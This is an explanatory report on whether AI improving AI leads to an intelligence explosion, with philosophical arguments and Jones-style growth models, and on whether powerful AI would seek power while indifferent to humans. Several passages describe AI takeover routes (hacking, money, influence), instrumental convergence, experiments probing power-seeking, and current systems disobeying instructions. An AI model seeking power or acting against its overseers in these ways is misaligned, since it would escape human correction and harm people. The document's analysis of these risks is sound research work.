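# Is an AI singularity unlikely, and would powerful AI ignore humans while seeking power?

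## What the two claims say and where they came from

An intelligence explosion is a large, AI-driven speed-up of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which advances that would have taken years take months or less. A singularity, in the word's wider use, is the break in human history that such an explosion would cause. People have argued over both ideas since the 1960s, and two claims recur. One is that AI improving AI will not set off an explosion or a singularity. The other is that very capable AI systems would pursue power and ignore human concerns. The first claim is about the speed of technical progress and the second is about how the resulting systems would behave, so either could be true without the other. People can easily merge them into a single story in which a machine quickly improves itself and then takes over.

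### Good's argument of 1965

The first claim is a reply to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good meant a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". The current term is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than its human designers had, and its successors would do it better still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would soon be no match for the machines. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the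 twentieth century.

The loop in this argument is now called recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found that writers use the term inconsistently. Some mean any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology. Others mean one that has fully automated its own improvement, and others emphasize acceleration. The plainest meaning is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, whether or not progress speeds up. In that sense the loop already exists. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Someone can accept all of this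 and still think an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

The sceptic denies Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for something that AI cannot supply. For example, the tenth improvement might be so much harder than the ninth that the extra intelligence gained by then doesn't make up for it. Economists measure this using the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

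Two other quantities matter. The first is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Compute is the computing hardware and processing that developers use to train AI, run it and test research ideas. If a company had a million AI systems doing research but no more compute for experiments than before, how much the extra labour helped would depend on this elasticity. The second quantity is the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes, from an AI system to the improved system it helps to build. Chan and colleagues note that training runs alone can take three months or more.

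If all this turns out favourably, the result is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. An explosion driven by software alone would require this acceleration, but the acceleration could also be too mild or too brief to fit years of progress into months.

### Three things a sceptic might be denying

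The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and added that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence, which might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Such minds would speed up progress and create still more intelligent minds on a shorter timescale, until "a new reality rules". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

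In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) used "singularity" for a period of extremely fast technological change in which people merge with their machines. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would remain finite but be so extreme that the changes would "appear to rupture the fabric of human history".

That sentence separates two things a sceptic might deny. The stricter one is growth that reaches infinity at a definite date. Ordinary exponential growth never does this, because each doubling takes as long as the last. But if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the date at which it reaches infinity is its singularity. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a model by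 the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the first doubling of machine intelligence takes 7.5 months. Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

Taken literally, the last step is impossible. Chan and colleagues take an explosion very seriously but still rule out infinite growth, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can operate only so fast. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. Population did grow very fast for decades, but then it slowed, so a curve can be roughly right for a while and wrong about its end. Someone who expects an explosion can therefore deny that growth becomes infinite and concede very little.

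It is more consequential to deny that years of AI progress could be compressed into months. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, without anything becoming infinite. Chan and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion, and this report does too. Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, use the phrase only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The two groups could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

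Even if AI progress did compress in this way, it might not bring a break in human history. Scientific experiments take time, as does setting up supply chains for specialised materials or complying with regulation. AI might also get much better at narrow tasks, such as optimising benchmarks of AI research, without getting much better across the broad range of economically valuable work. Thorstad rejects a still more demanding hypothesis, in which machine intelligence keeps growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude and human destiny rests with the machines. A burst that packed three years of AI progress into three months and then stalled would be an intelligence explosion, but it would probably fall well short of that hypothesis.

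In 2026 the meaning of "singularity" became looser again. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, collected declarations that it had arrived, made by Elon Musk in January, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in July, and by the founders of the payments company Stripe in August. Stripe's founders cited commercial signs, such as a more than twofold increase in the number of companies incorporating through one of its products. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, published a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in which the singularity "has now begun", meaning that AI is speeding up science as a whole to a pace that people find hard to follow.

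Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is also one of 22 co-authors on the September paper by Chan and colleagues. They wrote that productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. The two statements are compatible, because the singularity, as Clark uses the word, can begin before AI research starts to accelerate itself. So "the singularity is here", whether from Clark or from Stripe, is not by itself evidence against the first claim.

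### Power, and three ways to ignore people

The second claim grew out of the same passage by Good. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The quotation site organism.earth ends the sentence just before this condition. Vinge included the condition when he quoted Good, but thought that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

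The claim is that capable AI systems would seek power and would give people no weight while doing so. Power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, access, influence or freedom from interference. The usual reason for expecting AI to seek it is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. Giving people no weight means being indifferent to their welfare, not hostile to them. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this distinction under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". It dismissed the resentful robot as science fiction and thought it more plausible that AI would endanger people by competing for scarce resources they need to survive.

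"Ignoring humans" can then mean leaving them alone, or harming them as a side effect. A person who never thinks about robins mostly leaves them in peace, but one day removes the hedge they nest in to build a garage. The person is as indifferent to the robins as before, but now wants the ground under the hedge.

People also say that an AI system ignored them when it disregarded their instructions, but that is different from being indifferent to their welfare. A system might refuse an order because it gives weight to the people the order would hurt, or it might follow every order exactly and do damage that nobody had thought to forbid. Chan and colleagues report that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, which is a fault but doesn't show whether they are indifferent to anyone's welfare.

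The early writers also did not assume that powerful AI would be indifferent to humans. Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge found the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but admitted that most of his friends did not believe it because it is so hard to say what the stronger party gains by following the rule.

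### Why neither claim settles the other

The best-known argument for catastrophe does tie the claims together. In the version that Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI improves itself so quickly that one system gets far ahead of everybody else, and instrumental convergence then helps to explain why it would use its lead badly. Take the explosion away and that argument weakens, but other routes to the same end remain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, has argued from more ordinary means such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. All four combinations are coherent:

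| | Capable AI gives weight to human concerns | Capable AI seeks power and gives them none |
|---|---|---|
| **No intelligence explosion** | AI keeps improving without a runaway, and people have years to adapt to systems that take their interests into account. | AI systems gain money, access and influence gradually, as people hand over more work to them. |
| **Intelligence explosion** | Years of advances arrive in months, and medical cures and other benefits come much sooner. | Systems far beyond human ability appear before anyone has time to notice the problem or correct it. |

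The top right-hand square is the only one where both claims are true. The bottom left-hand square is riskier than it looks, because people can misuse AI that means them no harm. Chan and colleagues warn that a government or company with such a lead could escape the usual checks on its power.

Although the two claims are logically independent, the speed of AI progress can still affect how dangerous power-seeking AI would be. In an intelligence explosion, people would have less time to find faults in each new system and a smaller part in building it, so a given chance of dangerous behaviour would matter more. Slower progress gives rivals time to compete for power and everyone else time to react, which Thorstad argues makes a takeover harder to start.

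### How developers make and run these systems

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first adjust these so that the network predicts text, much of it from the internet. They then train it on expert demonstrations and, increasingly, on its own attempts at tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. This last method reinforces whatever behaviour passes the check, which may not be quite what the developers wanted. An AI system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended.

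Developers turn a model into an agent by putting it in a loop with tools. The model takes an instruction and writes a command, ordinary software runs the command and returns the result, and the model uses the result to select its next step. This loop sometimes continues for hours. A company can run as many copies as its compute allows. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers.

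### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can reveal a missing step, such as the one behind Good's "unquestionably", but it cannot measure r. Mathematical models can show exactly what would have to be true for progress to run away. However, economists have checked the equations against growth of a few percent a year, so applying them to an explosion, which would involve double-digit rates or more, is extrapolation. The estimates of r come from historical data, but compute was also growing rapidly in that period, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from the research itself.

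Controlled tests are better at isolating causes. An experiment that gives AI to some people but not others can measure uplift, meaning how much faster or more productive AI makes people. Success on a benchmark, however, may not carry over into ordinary work. Company records cover ordinary work, but outsiders see only what companies choose or have to release. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking for basic figures, such as how laboratories divide their research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

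For the second claim, experimenters can put a model in a situation where taking power would help it and record what it does, which shows how it behaves in the situation they designed. A real-world incident shows that something can happen, but estimating how often it happens also requires counting the runs without incident, and the motive is usually open to dispute. Expert forecasts can combine all this evidence, but they record what people believe, and the early ones are a reason for caution. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, which didn't happen, and the period Vinge predicted runs until 2030.

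## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Good argued in a single sentence that one clever machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers broke the reasoning into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Thorstad gives the most detailed reply, which offers five reasons for doubt and criticizes the arguments of Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Much of the disagreement is about how large a speed-up each side has in mind. An objection that rules out infinite growth may barely weaken the case for ten years of progress in one year.

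### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then short:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
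4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualified every line of the argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a nuclear war, a lack of resources or a decision not to go ahead. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept the argument and still deny that years of AI progress will ever happen in months. Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

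In support of premise 1, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. Premise 2 requires a method of making AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't such a method, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

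The explosion comes from premise 3, which rests on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, then after 49 generations the latest system is over 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never reaches 22 percent, however many generations follow. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument. He was content for the thesis to hold for one type of system over the first hundred generations or so, so the objection that all growth stops eventually does not defeat the argument.

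Chalmers offered little evidence for the thesis. Chalmers suggested that the gap in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Limiting the example to design ability doesn't fix it, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

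Thorstad is right about Turing. The last point is dated, however, because AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. These systems have some ability to design their successors, and the open question is whether that ability grows in proportion.

Chalmers more or less agreed that this was the crux. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a response to 26 commentaries, he admitted to having no knockdown argument and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He also passed on a parody by a teacher who had attended a discussion at Berkeley. The parody defines a superteacher as someone better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The parody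 has the same form as Good's argument, but its conclusion is hard to take seriously because there is no reason given to think that a teacher who is 10 percent better will have pupils who teach 10 percent better. AI design may well be different, but this still has to be shown.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the same issue look more measurable. In Thorstad's account, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence.

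Once a system does its own design work, its optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If doubling its intelligence doubles that power and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though this growth may be quite slow. To get hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date, Bostrom had to assume that recalcitrance halves every time intelligence doubles.

Bostrom looked for support in the history of computing. If a constant amount of design effort doubled a system's capacity every 18 months, the tenth doubling would add hundreds of times as many units as the first for the same effort, so each unit would take far less effort. The reasoning is valid, but Thorstad replies that neither assumption fits the record. The semiconductor industry kept hardware improving only by putting in far more research effort, and doubling hardware capacity does not double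 intelligence. With these corrections, recalcitrance (the effort needed for each unit of improvement) has been rising, and Bostrom's formula no longer gives even exponential growth.

Bostrom also had five more specific reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI were a computer emulation of somebody's brain, engineers could simplify it to run faster, or emulate other people as well. They could also give a system more to learn from, up to the entire Library of Congress, or run it on more or better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of this could happen but sees only ordinary improvements that would run out. Humanity, for example, already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it.

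Bostrom's remaining reasons are that only a single software insight might be missing, and that a system might reach a level of general reasoning at which it could start improving itself rapidly. Thorstad replies that these reasons restate the hope behind the hypothesis without giving evidence for it. That criticism was fair when Bostrom wrote in 2014, but the idea of a threshold is now more than a hope because people can observe how AI research changes as AI does more of it.

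### How much the defenders have to prove

Thorstad's own case begins with the burden of proof. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and it is extraordinary to claim that growth will continue until machines exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed mice. Even fast growth usually falls short of that. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. So Thorstad thinks people should give the hypothesis a low probability until its defenders produce many excellent reasons for it, rather than just showing that nothing rules it out.

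One response to the objections is to defend a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini distinguish a weak version from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it and faces less compelling objections, but is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar conclusion. It treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

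Readers of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about whether a short burst of growth would count as a singularity. One asked why the growth had to be "sustained" when a few days of it might be enough. The reply was that a brief acceleration would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The first reader answered that the break comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents and no longer control their own fate, whatever happens to growth afterwards.

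The first reader seems right that the length of the burst is not what matters most. A tenfold gain might change very little if it starts far below human ability, but could change a great deal if it starts just below. Thorstad's demand for evidence still applies to the claim that a short burst could matter, but that evidence need not show growth across many orders of magnitude.

Another reader questioned whether accelerating growth is extraordinary, citing an analysis by David Roodman that found the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run. The reader conceded that this does not imply an intelligence explosion.

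### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the easiest fish first, and the remaining ones are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad allows that replacing the researchers with AI would help a little, because machines can hold more of the accumulated knowledge in memory, but the remaining discoveries would still be harder to make.

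Progress can still accelerate even if all of that is true. Suppose each doubling of AI software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, each doubling also lets the same computers do twice as much research a month. The second doubling then takes three quarters as long as the first, because AI does 1.5 times the work at twice the speed. If the first took a year, the tenth would take less than a month. But if each doubling needed three times as much research as the one before, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, and progress would keep slowing.

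Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is above 1 in the accelerating case and below 1 in the other.

A reader of the *Summary* post made this point against Thorstad's blog, while noting that the published paper avoids the mistake. In the paper, Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the hypothesis already account for falling research productivity, but replies that even a small rate of decline becomes large when it compounds over many rounds. Although that is correct, growth in research effort compounds too. A steep enough fall in productivity could therefore prevent even a modest speed-up, but knowing only that productivity falls isn't enough to judge whether to expect an explosion.

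### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad illustrates bottlenecks using a computer program. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of its processes but not the rest, the program can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad concludes that a fast and sustained explosion requires overcoming every major bottleneck.

Any permanent bottleneck in AI research would rule out infinite growth, and so a sustained intelligence explosion, but whether it also rules out a large finite speed-up depends on how much of the work has to wait for it. If nine tenths of the work could be done almost instantly while the last tenth stayed at today's pace, research would go nearly ten times as fast, which is already enough for an intelligence explosion. If only half the work could speed up, research could never go more than twice as fast.

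Most of the bottlenecks Thorstad lists are physical, such as mining materials, building factories and supplying energy. They would slow an intelligence explosion that relied on better hardware. But a software explosion could start on existing chips, and would be held up only if researchers ran short of compute for experiments.

Thorstad's argument from physical limits draws on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The smallest transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy goes through them, and new semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers had conceded that physics forbids endless growth, but thought the human brain was probably nowhere near the limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of it. If he is right, the laws of physics still allow intelligence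 to grow far beyond the human level.

Shortages of energy and money threaten a finite speed-up more than the limits set by physics do, because they can take effect much earlier. Chalmers admitted that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

Even a low ceiling on the quality of thought might not matter much. Chalmers imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project, with hundreds of geniuses, achieved in five years. Its individual thoughts would not have to be better than a gifted human's, but Chalmers judged that it would still be as far above us as we are above dogs, if not mice.

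### Whether intelligence keeps pace with its inputs

Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, a factor of about 33 million. Hardly anybody thinks that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence follows the same pattern, it could grow exponentially only if hardware grew faster than exponentially.

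This is a serious objection, but it depends on the choice of scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which every 400-point lead multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), a sceptical paper, points out that exponential growth in intelligence is linear when measured on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers had also noticed this problem, and answered that the argument needs a measure close to our intuitive idea of intelligence. Nobody has such a measure for machines, so it is hard to say whether the gains in chess were small or enormous. Thorstad invites proponents of an intelligence explosion to supply a metric that grows exponentially.

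A better response may be to stop measuring intelligence. Chalmers showed that the argument still works with any ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, provided that other abilities people care about rise along with it. One of the forum readers preferred an economic version, which tracks the price of the amount of research a human researcher does in a year. If that price falls fast enough, the amount of research could explode, however each system's intelligence is measured.

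Davidson and Kirk-Giannini assume by default that doubling the compute doubles the research, and they count software improvements as extra compute. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that chatbots need exponentially more compute for linear gains in accuracy, and that identical copies don't bring the different ideas and training that new colleagues would. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies would work on many tasks in parallel instead of making one answer more accurate. In Kirk-Giannini's example, copies of a talented engineer named Ava could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring humans has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The critic accepted this for a couple of copies, but thought a whole company of Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory".

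Both could be right at different scales. Ten Avas might do almost ten times the work of one, but it is hard to believe that a million would do a million times as much. If the benefit of extra copies starts shrinking early, r is lower than in the simple calculation, which would make a finite explosion less likely as well as an infinite one.

### Chollet's argument from the pace of science

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for AI, doubts that more effort makes science go faster. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he observed that the number of scientists had grown exponentially for centuries, and computing power for fifty years, while real understanding had advanced at a roughly constant rate. Physics may even have progressed slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. Computers had become about a million times faster since 1960, but libraries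 of algorithms were only a few times better.

Chollet explained this using a toy model. A new field contains a fixed number of possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, all with the same total effort available, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries possible with that effort. On average over 100 simulations, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

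Chollet then imagined a self-improving AI in the same position, where every discovery makes it faster but is less valuable than the last by a constant factor. The total speed-up therefore approaches a ceiling, the value of new discoveries shrinks towards zero, and progress dies away "like that of a frustrated grad student".

The argument depends mostly on each researcher achieving less than the last by a constant factor, and Chollet's own figures don't fit that pattern very well. The second researcher achieved 61 percent less than the first, but the third achieved only 21 percent less than the second. If the value of discoveries fell slowly enough, the AI's growing speed could more than make up for the decline. Chollet acknowledged that the model was rough. He chose random distributions because there were no data, and he told readers to treat the model as something from a random blog.

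Even on Chollet's assumptions, the model rules out only an explosion that continues indefinitely with fixed resources. Progress could still be exponential for a while if enough big discoveries remained. An AI could also sustain linear progress if its computing resources grew exponentially, or faster progress if they grew fast enough.

Chollet later made a different case in an essay whose summary Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. According to the summary, Chollet argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He describes a brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, tools, other people and a culture, and argues that the current bottleneck is the environment, not the brain. On the AI Podcast, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real, but said that it typically doesn't lead to an explosion because improving one part of a system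 makes another part the bottleneck.

Chalmers had already answered critics who stressed the body and culture. If intelligence needs these things, he argued, developers can give an AI a robot body and other intelligent systems to live among. This answers the worry that a disembodied program could never be intelligent, but not the worry about speed. An AI that needs the results of a year-long trial has to wait a year, however well it understands its surroundings. But in software research, much of the relevant environment is a computer, which can run many experiments at once. Chollet's objection is therefore much stronger against an explosion in medicine or manufacturing than against one in AI research.

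### Adoption, and the choice to stop

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extend the point about the environment to the whole economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. After researchers invent a method, somebody has to turn it into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be particularly slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also argue that the outside world limits innovation itself, because developers of self-driving cars, for example, have to learn from real roads and can only do that as fast as is safe.

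Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is against a sudden break in human history. It is a weaker argument against AI research speeding up, since an AI company can use a new method on its next model without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. A company might make a decade's worth of AI progress in a year while most of its customers were still working out how to use the previous year's models. The argument would also apply to the research if improvements depended on feedback from those customers.

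The two do not claim that slow adoption would hold back every conceivable AI. Later in 2025, they wrote an article with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has automated research leading quickly to superintelligence. Both groups agreed that sufficiently general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future, but they still disagreed about how likely that was.

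Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a decision not to continue, rather than slow adoption or diminishing returns. People might decide not to build the next generation of machines, or the machines might decide that creating successors was not in their interests. Such a decision would prevent a modest speed-up as surely as an infinite one, but only if everyone capable of continuing made it or submitted to it. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, their consensus was that the American government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop such machines first.

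## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

If nobody decides to stop, the dispute over diminishing returns is about which of two exponents is larger. Most of the recent models of AI improving AI build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Growth models of this kind can explain why economies grew at a roughly constant rate in the twentieth century even though the number of researchers grew exponentially. Jones had human researchers in mind, and the newer models replace them with software.

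### Jones's equation and the threshold

For AI software, the equation is:

Rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the software level, meaning how much useful work the software gets out of a given amount of compute. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

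The other exponent contains β (beta), which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If β were 0, a fixed team would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain halves by the time the software is four times as good. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so the workforce has to grow to keep progress steady.

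Dividing the equation by A gives the software's percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. To keep this rate constant, the workforce has to grow fast enough for L^λ to rise in proportion to A^β. Doubling the workforce multiplies L^λ by 2^λ, and A^β rises by the same factor when the software doubles λ/β times. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of the workforce supports 1.2 doublings of the software.

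Now suppose AI does all the research. Labour becomes C × A, where C is the compute available for running AI researchers, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

Growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If compute is fixed, A is the only thing on the right that changes. The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, falls if λ is smaller and stays constant if the two are equal. So the threshold is at λ/β = 1, or r = 1. At that point, each doubling of the AI workforce produces exactly one doubling of the software, which doubles the workforce again.

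Notation differs between papers. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the combined equation before dividing by A. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1, while the ratio λ/β is 1.2. Both quantities have a threshold at 1 but generally differ elsewhere, so an estimate of one cannot be used as an estimate of the other.

Replacing L with C × A also treats better AI as simply more AI. Ord points out that the model therefore describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worries that the model may be too optimistic, because AI researchers could be weak in some respect that copying cannot fix. If quantity always made up for quality, some number of first-year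 computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible.

### How much difference the threshold makes

Take β as 0.5, and suppose that the first doubling of the software after AI takes over the research lasts four months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply the software level by 1,024, so a thousandfold gain takes this long:

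| λ | r (λ/β) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7.5 months | 56 months |

With λ at 0.6, a second thousandfold gain would take 15 months and a third 7.5, so in the model the software becomes infinitely good after 60 months. With λ at 0.4, the second thousandfold gain would take more than nine years. The two cases differ enormously in the long run, but the times they take to reach the first thousandfold gain differ by less than a factor of two.

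The starting speed matters at least as much. If the first doubling took one month instead of four, a thousandfold gain would take about 7.5, 10 or 14 months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the pace of AI software progress at roughly one doubling every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. At six months per doubling, a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, takes five years. AI researchers could therefore produce five years' worth of software gains in 14 months with r at only 0.8, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

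An r above 1 is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but not for an intelligence explosion. A large enough jump at the moment of automation could compress years of progress into months without any acceleration afterwards. Ord makes the same point with a constant tenfold speed-up, which would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. Showing that r is below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but leaves open how large the initial jump would be.

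Forethought worked through an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly thirtyfold improvement in just under a year. If r is 3 instead, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These times change faster than those in the table partly because the example sets λ to 1, which leaves out the stepping-on-toes effect.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

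In Jones's equation, any growth that stays faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this happens because the equation writes the speed of progress as a power of A, and that under some other formulas growth can stay faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

If software at level A improves at speed f(A), a small gain takes a time proportional to 1/f(A). The software reaches infinity at a finite date only if these times, added up over every level from today's upwards, have a finite total. The total is finite when f(A) is A to any power above 1, even 1.001, but infinite when f(A) is A × log A, although growth under that rule still eventually overtakes every exponential. Software that started at level 2 and followed this rule would reach 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 at equal intervals of time, and its level would remain finite at every date.

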